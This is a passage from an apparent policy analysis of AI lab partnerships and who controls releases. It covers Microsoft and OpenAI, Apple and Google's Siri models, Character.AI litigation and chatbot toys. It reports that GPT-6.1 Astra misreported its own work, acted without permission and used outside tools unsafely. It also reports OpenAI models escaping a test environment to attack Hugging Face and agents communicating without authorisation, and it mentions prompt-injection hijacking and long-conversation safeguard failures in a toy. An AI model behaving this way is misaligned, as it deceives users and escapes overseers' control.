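They are surely right about the payments, and AGI can no longer end Microsoft's exclusivity because it has already ended. It is less certain whether AGI still affects Microsoft's access to the research methods. Under the 2025 agreement, that access would end early if the panel verified AGI, and the companies did not mention this term in April. If that term survived, the panel still has to decide whether AGI has been reached. The companies did not mention the safety guardrails either, but an amendment normally leaves the terms it doesn't touch in force, so the guardrails probably still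 apply to models developed after AGI. If nobody has to declare AGI any more, though, it may be hard to tell which models those are.

The amendment probably made it easier for OpenAI to stand up to Microsoft, because OpenAI can now turn to other cloud providers, but it also has to please more companies. David Berry, an analyst quoted by Foley, said that Microsoft can choose among the best models, while OpenAI has to be the best to attract cloud providers. A lab in that position may hesitate to impose stricter release conditions than its competitors do.

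Wider distribution also makes a faulty model harder to withdraw. OpenAI can stop serving the model from its own systems, but it may have to ask Microsoft and AWS to do the same. Microsoft also has a licence through 2032, and the companies have not disclosed whether OpenAI can suspend it for a single model that turns out to be dangerous.

### Could Microsoft have released GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and worse at asking permission before continuing with tasks. Jain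 said it also sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI confirmed that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had launched the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it already had a new product to sell, which must have made the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra easier.

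There is no report that Microsoft wanted to release GPT-6.1 Astra itself. Whether it could have done so depends partly on when its licence begins to cover a new model. The companies have published the licence's end date, but not this detail. Microsoft may have had rights to GPT-6.1 Astra before OpenAI decided to shelve it if the licence covers a model as soon as OpenAI finishes training it, but never acquired them if the licence covers a model only once OpenAI releases it.

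OpenAI might also argue that a shelved model becomes internal and so counts as research. Under the 2025 terms, that would have shortened Microsoft's rights but not removed them. The published terms specify how long those rights last, but not what Microsoft may do with research models, so it might be allowed to study GPT-6.1 Astra but not to sell it.

Microsoft would also have needed a copy of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had GPT-4 months before OpenAI released it to the public, and a promise that products will launch first on Azure gives both companies a reason to prepare early. Microsoft may already have had GPT-6.1 Astra on its servers, since the launch was only days or weeks away, but neither company has said so.

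If Microsoft had had both the right to use the model and a copy of it, it could have made a reasonable case for using it in some products. A model that takes actions without permission is a serious problem in an agent with access to somebody's email, but much less of one in a program that can only summarise documents. The model's dishonesty would have been harder to contain, because users of almost any product need to know what the software has done. Microsoft would also have had to explain why it disagreed with OpenAI, which had tested the model and rejected it.

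Microsoft would also have risked lawsuits, damage to its reputation and worse relations with a company whose next model it wanted. Those are strong reasons to hold back, but they are weaker than a prohibition because Microsoft could weigh them differently if a competitor were about to overtake it.

Microsoft could perhaps have retrained the model instead to try to remove the faults, then released it under another name, since its rights under the 2025 agreement covered weights and fine-tuning code. The altered model would have needed fresh tests, and it is unclear from the public terms whether OpenAI would have had to approve it.

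Amazon was in a weaker position than Microsoft. It was to distribute OpenAI's products, and published accounts of its deal mention no general licence to OpenAI's technology like Microsoft's. OpenAI could keep GPT-6.1 Astra off Bedrock by not giving Amazon the model.

A short clause would settle most of this if it limited Microsoft's licence to models that OpenAI has approved for release, and ended the licence for any model whose approval OpenAI later withdraws. The contract may already contain such a clause, though if it does, the companies have had little reason to keep it secret.

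### The Safety and Security Committee

The strongest formal power to stop a release at OpenAI belongs to its Safety and Security Committee. A nonprofit controls OpenAI's business and appoints the directors of its public benefit corporation. When OpenAI reorganised in 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object on certain conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists these conditions, and OpenAI signed similar terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

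The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the corporation's board meetings but may not be one of its directors. The committee can require safeguards, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. OpenAI also agreed to give the committee, by contract, "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions relating to safety and security. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

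These promises have some legal force. A dispute over the memorandum would go to a San Francisco court, and OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority. Microsoft and OpenAI's joint safety board had no known outside enforcer of this kind.

Kolter testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had held up other releases. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by advocates who monitor OpenAI's promises, counts this in the company's favour, though it notes that the dates and reasons are not public. It is not known whether the committee had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff attributes the concerns about the model to researchers who tested it.

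The committee probably cannot order a partner such as Microsoft or Amazon to stop running a model. The memorandum covers OpenAI, its "controlled affiliates" and the corporation's own actions. Microsoft owns a large part of OpenAI, but OpenAI does not control Microsoft, and Microsoft did not sign the memorandum.

The committee could act earlier, when OpenAI is about to hand the model over to Microsoft. Delivery is an action by the corporation, so the committee could presumably block it on safety grounds. It could also refuse to approve a new partnership unless OpenAI had a way to recall its models.

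Blocking delivery might breach the contract with Microsoft if that contract entitles Microsoft to each model as soon as it is ready. The memorandum is dated 27 October 2025, the day before the companies announced their new agreement, so their lawyers could have made the two consistent. If they did not, OpenAI might have to pay damages for following its own committee's decision. The rule that directors must ignore shareholders' financial interests would then help the committee, because the cost to shareholders could not justify overruling it.

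Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained what it counts as a matter of "safety and security". If OpenAI treats delivery to a licence holder as ordinary business, the committee might never see it. The committee is made up of part-time board members and has no known staff of its own.

The reviewers are campaigners, but they cite a troubling example. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public. OpenAI's staff had noticed agents communicating without permission as early as May, and the reviewers could not establish whether anyone had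 told the committee about the earlier failures. Those failures happened on systems that OpenAI ran itself. The committee is less likely to hear about a trial on a partner's servers, unless a contract requires the partner to report it.

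## Apple and Google: the co-developed models behind Siri

On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced that they would work together for several years on the models behind Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI features on its devices. Apple had struggled to get those features working well on its own. Google (2026) and Apple wrote in a joint statement that Apple's next models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". They did not disclose the price, but Bloomberg put it at $1 billion a year, according to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*.

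Apple presented five new models on 8 June. Siri AI, the assistant that runs on them, reached the public as a beta in September.

### Five models and one assistant

Two of the five models run on the device. The smaller, AFM 3 Core, has 3 billion weights. AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion, but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time so that it can run in a phone's limited memory. The other three run on servers. AFM 3 Cloud is what Apple calls its "workhorse", ADM 3 Cloud makes and edits images, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro is for the most demanding work, such as complex reasoning and tasks in which the model operates other software.

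A program called the system orchestrator sends each request to one of the models, based on the request's difficulty and the personal information it needs. A user who gets a bad answer may therefore not know which model produced it, or whether it came from the phone or a Google data centre.

Siri AI's main features, according to Apple (2026), include searching a person's messages, emails and photos, reading what is on the screen, and taking actions in apps, such as drafting an email or sharing pictures. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, Viticci (2026) found the models "subpar compared to the competition" but thought the assistant had an advantage in its access to personal data and apps. That access also makes its mistakes more serious, because even a fairly weak model can do real damage if it sends the wrong photos to somebody's employer.

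### How much of Gemini is in the models

The companies have described Google's part in several ways. In January they said the models would be "based on" Gemini. In June Apple called them "custom-built in collaboration with Google", while NVIDIA, which makes the chips for the largest model, wrote that they were "custom-built by Apple and Google". According to MacRumors, Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told reporters, "The amount of the Google Assistant we use is none."

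These accounts are compatible because Federighi's denial was narrow. He said that Apple did not use the models Google deploys to its customers or the code in Google's app, and did not use Google Search as its source of knowledge. This did not rule out Apple using an unreleased version of Gemini or training its own models on Gemini's answers. At the same briefing, the executive Amar Subramanya confirmed that Apple had trained four of the five models on Gemini's answers.

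Apple's technical description suggests that these four models are not just Gemini renamed. AFM 3 Core Advanced chooses which weights to load with a method that Apple researchers invented. AFM 3 Cloud builds on a design that *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025) described before Apple's agreement with Google. Apple also says that it did the early training on cloud TPUs, chips that Google designs, then did its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers.

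Apple adds that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before they were specialised, but does not say what that foundation was. It might have been a partly trained model from Google, or one that Apple trained using Google's methods. All five models could have inherited any fault in it.

Google's contribution to AFM 3 Cloud Pro is the least clear. Subramanya's remark about Gemini's outputs covered the other four models, and he said only that Cloud Pro's quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models". Cloud Pro could be a fine-tuned version of Gemini, in which case Google's engineers would already know a good deal about its weaknesses. They would know much less if Apple trained it separately.

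### What Apple may do with Gemini

Most of what is publicly known about Apple's rights over Gemini itself comes from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information, a technology news outlet. In January a person involved in the project told the outlet that Apple could fine-tune Gemini on its own and ask Google to change how the model worked, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple to fine-tune Gemini independently, no Google branding on Siri, more* (2026). In March The Information reported, citing one person with direct knowledge of the arrangement, that Apple had "complete access" to Gemini in its own data centres and could use it to make smaller models.

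Subramanya's later account supports the claim about smaller models. It does not settle whether Apple has Gemini's weights, because Apple could have collected the outputs from a model on Google's servers. "Complete access" most naturally means that Apple has a copy. If so, Google would have no practical way to take the model back, much like OpenAI after it gave Microsoft GPT-3.

Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, thought the clearest sign of a deep agreement was Apple's right to run Gemini-based models in its own data centres. A company that merely put its label on Google's service would not need that right. Apple's plans in June fit this reading, since it built two of the three server models for its own chips.

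The right to fine-tune matters most for how Siri behaves, because it lets Apple decide, without asking Google, how the assistant replies to a medical question or an insult. Apple may need Google's help with a fault that further training cannot remove, but neither company has said whether Google must help, or how quickly.

According to The Information's January report, answers in the prototype carried no Google or Gemini branding. Apple has credited Google in public, but the released models and the assistant have Apple's names. Someone who asks Siri a question may not know that Google was involved, and would naturally take any complaint to Apple.

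Google has more practical power over Cloud Pro because it hosts the model. Apple wanted NVIDIA's latest chips, and Google had them in its data centres. InfoQ (2026) notes that the companies have not disclosed how much capacity Google promised or which regions it covers, so it is unclear how soon Apple could move the model elsewhere. If Google switched off the machines, Apple could presumably send the requests to AFM 3 Cloud instead, and many users would notice only that Siri had become worse at difficult tasks.

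Apple and Google have not described anything like the joint safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI set up, or announced any rules from Google on what Siri may be used for. Their contract is secret and may give Google rights over safety decisions or permitted uses, but Apple alone announced the models and chose where and when to release the assistant.

### A host that cannot read the requests

Cloud Pro runs under Private Cloud Compute, the privacy system Apple introduced in 2024 for its own servers. The phone checks a server's software, then encrypts the request so that only that software can read it. The server decrypts the request inside a protected part of the hardware, which is meant to keep out even the company that owns the machine. The model generates its answer there, and the server encrypts it and sends it back without keeping a copy.

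Apple added further protections for Google's data centres. A separate protected environment keeps the encryption keys away from anything that arrives from outside, and the software that runs the model restarts often to limit how long a successful attack could last. Requests also pass through relays run by other companies. Converge Digest explains that these relays and anonymous authentication together prevent Apple from linking a request to a particular person.

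Outside researchers can check much of this. Apple promised to publish the software and to let researchers experiment on live servers, as it had done in part for the original system (described in Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*). But Apple wrote in June that it would phase in the protections on Google's machines during the summer preview, so some early testers may have used Cloud Pro with weaker protection than the public got later. The checks also concern privacy, so a researcher can use them to confirm that a server deletes a conversation, but not to judge whether the model gave good advice in it.

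Private Cloud Compute makes misuse much harder to detect because neither Apple nor Google can review requests the way Microsoft does on Foundry or AWS does for some of Anthropic's models. If someone tried a hundred wordings of a request for help with a cyberattack, Apple could not tell that they all came from one person, so it could not suspend the account.

Some safeguards work without a record of conversations. Apple uses "guardrail models", which are presumably filters that can check a request or an answer before the server deletes it. It also sets daily limits on some features that use its servers, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*. The limits are probably mainly due to cost, since Apple plans to sell extra usage, but they also slow down large-scale misuse of the model.

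Apple can learn from users who agree to share their conversations. In test software for the Apple TV, MacRumors found the wording of a setting that asks people to let Apple "collect and use your text and audio interactions" with Siri. Conversations from volunteers may reveal common mistakes, but someone planning a crime is unlikely to turn the setting on. The Siri app also keeps a history for the user, so someone harmed by an answer may still have a copy to show a lawyer or journalist.

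The gap matters most in conversations where harm develops gradually. The Information reported that Apple wanted the new Siri to give fuller answers to people who said they felt lonely or disheartened. 9to5Mac called this risky, because vulnerable users had harmed themselves after talking to other chatbots. A filter that can detect an explicit threat of suicide and offer a helpline is less likely to detect dependence that grows over several weeks, particularly if each request contains only part of the history, and no employee at either company can read the rest.

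Apple still has a good case for its design. Siri AI handles private messages and photos, and a store of requests containing them would attract thieves and governments. Many people would be unwilling to confide in an assistant if they thought Apple or Google was reading their requests. But if Apple will learn about fewer failures after release, it has to find more of them beforehand.

### What Apple discloses about safety testing

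Apple says it has a safety taxonomy, a list of types of sensitive content that its models should handle with care. It trains the models to follow it in different languages, and has separate guardrail models for particular languages. Native speakers also take part in red teaming. This is useful because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply with it in Thai.

The June announcement contains no safety results, only a statement that the latest models "show significant progress". It gives precise figures for quality. Apple's graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to the previous year's server model on 64.7 percent of prompts and the older model on 8.7 percent, and scored Siri's new voice at 4.15 out of 5. Apple promised updated evaluations in a technical report later that summer. The June results came from models still in development, so even good safety scores would not have shown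 how the September versions behaved.

The safety measures in the announcement mostly concern the models' output. Siri AI can also take actions, and an email or web page may contain hidden instructions that cause an assistant to misuse its access. Apple warned of this danger when it argued against opening the iPhone to rival assistants, saying security researchers had already shown how AI systems could be hijacked to steal passwords and photos. The same attack could presumably be tried on Siri, but the announcement includes no test results for it.

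Google tests its most capable Gemini models for severe risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, under its Frontier Safety Framework. It also publishes model cards that summarise a model's tests and limits. Neither the joint statement nor Apple's June announcement mentions the framework or a model card, so it is unclear whether Google's procedures cover any of the five models.

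Some of Apple's models may not need strict safety tests. A model with 3 billion weights is unlikely to be much help to a skilled attacker, whatever it learned from Gemini. But if Subramanya is right about Cloud Pro's quality, it is similar to Google's best model and should go through tests as strict as Google's. Google's results for Gemini would be a useful start, but Apple would have to repeat the tests on Cloud Pro, since further training can weaken a model's safeguards. Viticci's low opinion of Apple's models makes these tests less urgent, though he was judging the models mainly as assistants.

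### The dispute over Europe

Apple released iOS 27 without Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, and blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that regulates the largest technology platforms. A European Commission spokesperson told Neowin (*EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU*, 2026) that the law requires Apple to give other companies access to "equivalent features" to those it gives its own products. If Siri could read messages and operate apps, a rival assistant would therefore be entitled to do the same.

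Apple argued that this would be dangerous. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple said it had proposed a "Trusted System Agent", an intermediary through which other assistants could use the same features safely. It wanted to launch Siri AI first and introduce the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, called the proposal a request for an exemption from the law. He said the decision not to launch was "Apple's and Apple's alone", Il Sole 24 Ore reported. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, discussed the matter with the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on 30 June, but the launch remained blocked (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks*). In August the two sides were still giving conflicting accounts, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026).

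Apple's security argument has some merit, since an assistant with access to every app would be a tempting target. But Apple planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on the Mac, and Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that other companies' software already has much more freedom there. The 18-month delay would also have given Siri a long head start over its competitors. Apple's commercial interest and its concern for security both led to the same proposal, so it is hard to tell how much each mattered.

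The dispute was about competition, not the models' safety, but it shows that Apple controlled the release. The Commission negotiated with Apple, and both sides treated the launch as Apple's decision. Google came up mainly in Regnier's passing remark that Siri AI was "powered by Google". The Commission can investigate Apple and fine it for breaking the DMA, so on this one subject Apple is accountable in Bovens's sense. The dispute does not settle who counts as the models' provider under the EU's separate law on AI.

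Apple also withheld Siri AI from China while it dealt with regulatory requirements there. In late October, it announced a test version of iOS that would bring some Apple Intelligence features to the country.

### Does it matter that Google cannot see Siri's use?

Apple can be seen as responsible for everything, which is convenient for the user. It sells the phone, shapes the models' behaviour, sets the filters and can withdraw the product. It would struggle to blame Google for a harmful answer after telling the public how little of Google's product it used. Apple's reputation also depends heavily on the iPhone, so it has a strong reason to be careful even where no law requires it.

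The opposing view is that Google knows Gemini best but cannot see what happens to the models made from it. A Google engineer might recognise a strange answer from Siri as a known weakness of Gemini, but would see it only if a user made it public. Apple's staff, who have less experience with Gemini, might treat the same answer as an isolated mistake.

This worry is reasonable, but the partnership is only partly to blame. Apple cannot read the requests either, because of the privacy system, and that would be true even if it had trained all five models alone and run them on its own servers. Google also knows less about Apple's models than about Gemini, since Apple did so much of the later training. It makes sense to hold Apple almost entirely responsible for the four models it refined with Gemini's outputs. The case for doing so is weaker for Cloud Pro, at least until the companies explain how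 they made it.

Google runs Gemini for its own customers and can learn about faults from their complaints, a source of knowledge that Apple lacks. Some of these faults may also exist in Apple's models. The companies have not said whether Google must tell Apple about them. Such a requirement would place little burden on Google, and nobody would have to read Siri users' messages to meet it.

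## Chatbots used by children: Google and Character.AI, OpenAI and toy makers

Apple and Google planned their work on Siri's models together, but Google had a looser connection with Character.AI, an app in which people chat with invented characters. Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI and rented computing power from Google, which later licensed their model and rehired them. After a 14-year-old user died, his mother sued Google and Character.AI, and a court had to consider whether Google had contributed enough to the app to be held liable, even though it did not run it.

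OpenAI sold ordinary access to its models to FoloToy, a small company in Singapore, then suspended that access after researchers found that FoloToy's teddy bear would discuss sex with them. OpenAI also agreed to develop products with Mattel, the maker of Barbie, though the two are not known to have released any.

### The founders' departure from Google

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on LaMDA, a language model for open-ended conversation. In 2021 they asked to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words, because people expect words to come from someone who means them. Google still encouraged both men to stay and continue developing the technology.

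This account comes from the complaint of Megan Garcia, the boy's mother, as summarised in the *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The court had not tested her allegations against evidence, because a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

The two engineers left Google in November 2021 and founded Character Technologies, which released Character.AI on the web about a year later. Google's refusal had kept LaMDA off the market, but it didn't prevent the people who knew most about the technology from building something similar at a company with no such policy.

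According to the complaint, Character.AI's designers made the characters seem human. The characters stammered, appeared to be typing, and often insisted they were real people when a user asked. Until August 2024, the app was rated for ages 12 and over.

In May 2023 Google began supplying Character Technologies with cloud services and specialised chips. In exchange it received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. In August 2024 Character Technologies announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a non-exclusive licence to Character's model. Google rehired the founders, hired several other key employees and gave up the note. Garcia's complaint called what remained "a shell of a company".

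A licence of this kind lets Google use the model but does not by itself give it any say over the app. Character Technologies remained responsible for the app and its young users, but the people who understood the model best went to Google. If the app then needed a difficult repair, Character Technologies would have had fewer engineers able to make it.

### Sewell Setzer and the lawsuit

Sewell Setzer, a schoolboy in Florida, began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and also to one that presented itself as a licensed therapist. His mother alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone and left his basketball team. His parents took him to a real therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media for his troubles.

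Sewell died by suicide in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with one of the characters. Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. Her claims included defective design, negligence and failure to warn parents of the danger.

A Google spokesperson said Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Google also said it had only a licensing agreement and no ownership stake (TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*).

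That is a good answer to claims about the August 2024 deal, which came six months after Sewell's death and so cannot have helped cause it. It answers claims about Google's earlier role less completely, because separate companies can still build one product together. Garcia's lawyers used two legal theories to argue that Google and Character.AI had done so.

### Google as the maker of a component

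Under Florida law, the maker of a part can be liable for harm from the finished product in two situations. The first is when the part was defective and caused the harm. The second is when the maker "substantially participates" in building the part into the product and the combination creates the defect that causes the harm, even if the part was sound.

Google argued that Character.AI contained no proprietary Google parts. The court agreed that using technology similar to LaMDA's would not be enough to make Google a supplier, since Google had made that technology public. But Garcia had also alleged that the model was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to its development.

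The court relied on the cloud deal to assess Google's participation. According to the complaint, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product" without Google's chips. The court considered Google's alleged involvement greater than that of a supplier in an earlier case, which had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. Designing the seats together did not make the supplier a substantial participant in putting them into the car, because most parts are meant to work inside something larger.

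Garcia alleged that the model's humanlike manner was a defect and that it led Sewell to attach too much meaning to what the characters wrote. Google's employees had described a similar danger in 2021. In May 2025 the court concluded that Garcia had alleged enough for the claim to proceed.

The comparison with car seats is a little unfair to Google. A seat supplier decides what the seat is like, whereas a company that rents out chips normally has no influence on what a chatbot says. The timing also gave Google an argument, because Character.AI was already running on the web months before the cloud deal. Garcia's lawyer Matthew Bergman called it historic that Google could be liable for supplying the digital infrastructure. His description makes the ruling sound broader than it was, because the court also relied on the allegation that Google had contributed to the model itself. If the evidence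 had shown that Google supplied only computing power, the theory would have been much weaker.

### Google as a knowing helper

The other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Garcia had to allege that Character Technologies had done wrong, that Google actually knew about the wrongdoing, and that Google gave the company substantial assistance. It was not enough to allege that Google had been careless or should have known.

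The court thought it plausible that Google had the necessary knowledge that the app was defective. Internal reports from Google's safety research had allegedly revealed LaMDA's defects, and Garcia contended that Character.AI was built on LaMDA.

The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points out the gap in this reasoning. Google's concerns dated from 2021, and so early in the case the court could not consider what either company had done about them since. Google might have believed that Character Technologies had dealt with the problem, and evidence of that could have defeated the claim later, before any trial.

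The reasoning could also discourage safety research. A company that had never studied LaMDA's dangers would have been harder to accuse of knowing about them. The component theory discourages such research less, because a maker's liability for a defective part does not depend on knowing about the defect.

Garcia had an easier time arguing that Google had assisted Character Technologies. Routine business services do not count as assistance, and in 2023 the Supreme Court refused to hold Twitter liable for terrorists who used its platform "just like everyone else". The court in Garcia's case considered Google's services different because only highly sophisticated customers could get them, and Google had allegedly tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. Under this approach, a lab or cloud provider is easier to sue the more closely it works with a partner.

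### Control, speech and the January 2026 settlement

The court gave little attention to whether Google could have made the app safer. To be negligent under Florida law, a defendant must have been in a position to control the risk. The court treated the defendants as a group and held that they met this requirement because they had released Character.AI to the public. Google, however, had not released the app, and it is not known to have had any right to set the app's age limit or change its filters. As the host, Google could presumably have suspended the service, but that would have been a drastic step if the aim was only to change how the chatbots behaved.

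Two other rulings helped Garcia against all the defendants. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas in the conversations. It also declined, at that stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech protected by the US Constitution. The court dismissed only her claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

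On 7 January 2026, before any trial, the parties told the court that they had reached "a mediated settlement in principle to resolve all claims" (The Sun Daily's *Google and Character.AI settle lawsuits over teen suicide linked to AI chatbot* (2026)). The agreement covered Character.AI, both founders and Google, according to ABC 17 News, and the defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Nolan's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (2026) reports that the families in these lawsuits alleged that Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves or harmed them psychologically. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause (JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026)).

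The companies did not publish the settlement terms, so it is unclear how much Google paid, if anything. Nobody established whether Google's technology was in the app, what Google knew, or whether the app caused Sewell's death. Later plaintiffs can cite the May 2025 order as an example of an argument that one judge accepted, but other courts need not follow it. A company in Google's position has good reasons to avoid a trial about a child's death, even one it might win, so the settlement does not show that Google expected to lose.

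### Testing the Kumma bear

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), which includes tests of toys that use AI chatbots. The group bought four for less than $200 each. One could not keep an internet connection, which left three: FoloToy's Kumma bear, a stuffed rocket called Grok from the company Curio, and a small robot called Miko 3.

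The researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs, violence and religion. They asked some questions at the start of a conversation and returned to the same subjects in conversations lasting from ten minutes to an hour. They also said they had to leave, to see whether the toys would prolong the conversation, and examined privacy and parental controls.

Kumma did worst on inappropriate content. It cost $99, had no stated age range, and ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. With that model, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, sometimes while advising them to ask an adult. In short conversations about mature subjects, it tended to give some information and then change the topic, but in longer ones it discussed sexual practices in detail and introduced explicit ideas the researchers had not mentioned.

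The researchers were adults and did not test the toys with children. They concede that a child would be unlikely to ask the same questions in the same way. A chatbot's answers also vary from one attempt to the next, so the results don't show how often Kumma would behave like this in an ordinary home. But the researchers found that its safeguards could fail badly when they kept pressing it, without using any technical methods.

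The fault was also foreseeable, because OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Miko 3 mostly avoided the problem because it did not retain one question when answering the next, a stricter version of the limit that Microsoft placed on Bing's chatbot in 2023. The safeguards on Curio's rocket kept working even in long conversations. Curio lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive a child's data, so the rocket may also have been using an OpenAI model. If it was, the difference probably came from the toy makers' instructions and filters.

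Kumma's owners could also switch it to another company's model through a web page. The toy gave its most detailed instructions for lighting a match while running on a model from Mistral, a French lab. Later accounts confused the models, and parents would find it even harder to know which lab to complain to. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* attributes the answers about knives and pills to Mistral's model, although the researchers got them from GPT-4o. State senator Stephen Padilla made roughly the opposite error in a letter published by the California State Senate (2026), writing as though an OpenAI model had given the instructions about matches.

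### OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy

OpenAI had told the researchers that its usage policies require companies to "keep minors safe" and that it monitors its services for violations. It also said that nobody under 13 may use its models. Murray and colleagues asked why, in that case, it let other companies put the models in toys for younger children.

Within days of the report, OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. An OpenAI spokesperson said the policies prohibit using its services to exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18 (Michigan Public (2025)). FoloToy stopped selling Kumma and announced a safety audit.

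On 25 November FoloToy said it had spent a "full week" on review and testing and was gradually restoring sales (Must Share News' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension*). The news agency AFP also found the Kumma bear on sale again (eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*). R.J. Cross, one of the researchers, told Futurism that a week seemed "on the short side". The new safeguards had some effect. When PIRG tested Kumma again in December, the bear no longer explained sexual practices or how to light matches, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

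It is much less clear which model the bear was using by then. FoloToy's website mentioned Coze, a chatbot service from the Chinese company ByteDance, but FoloToy's page for choosing a model offered two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Landymore took the GPT-5.1 options as a sign that OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access, but OpenAI later told PIRG that the access was still revoked (Futurism).

FoloToy may have been advertising a model it did not have, or it may have opened a new account under another name. Futurism thought the latter was quite possible after PIRG tested OpenAI's application process. OpenAI could presumably have investigated this from its own API traffic, but it did not publicly explain the discrepancy.

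OpenAI's quick suspension may have given FoloToy a reason to improve the toy. But OpenAI could withdraw only its own models, and FoloToy could replace them. If FoloToy had switched every bear to Mistral's model, OpenAI would have fully enforced its policy, but the instructions about matches would still have been available.

Other labs have trouble enforcing similar rules. Google forbids developers from using its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five AI toys whose sellers claimed the toys used Gemini. Some of those claims may be false, since the name of a well-known model helps sell toys.

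### OpenAI and Mattel

On 12 June 2025, Mattel and OpenAI announced a collaboration to "design, develop, and launch" products based on Mattel's brands, and promised "age-appropriate play experiences with an emphasis on innovation, privacy, and safety" (Global Toy News' *Mattel and OpenAI Announce Strategic Collaboration (PR)* (2025)). Mattel also began using ChatGPT Enterprise in its own offices, according to OpenAI's *Bringing the magic of AI to Mattel’s iconic brands* (2025), so part of the deal was an ordinary software sale.

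Mattel was to have the final say, although the announcement suggested joint design. *Mattel taps OpenAI to help it design toys, other products* (Buckley, 2025) reports that Josh Silverman, Mattel's chief franchise officer, said the company was not licensing its characters to OpenAI and remained in full control of the products. Possible products included digital assistants based on Mattel's characters and more interactive versions of games such as Uno.

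Mattel's "full control" probably did not extend to the model. If a Mattel product used OpenAI's API, OpenAI would still run the model and could cut off access, as it did with FoloToy. Mattel could decide what the product was for, write the model's instructions, add filters and choose when to release the product. The companies have not disclosed whether OpenAI must approve a product before launch, or who would be responsible for a harmful reply.

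A family suing over a Mattel toy might cite the promise to design and develop products together as evidence that OpenAI participated substantially, while OpenAI could cite Mattel's claim to full control. FoloToy, by contrast, seems to have bought much the same access as any other developer, so OpenAI could argue that it had supplied only a routine service. That argument would be a better defence against a charge of aiding and abetting than against a claim that the model itself was a defective part.

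Mattel's Hello Barbie doll, released in 2015, recorded a child's words, sent them over the internet and chose a reply from thousands of lines that writers had prepared. Mattel withdrew the doll after complaints about privacy and hacking, but it had been able to read every line before the doll went on sale. With a model that composes new replies, Mattel can only test a sample of conversations, and it depends on OpenAI to fix any fault that instructions and filters cannot correct.

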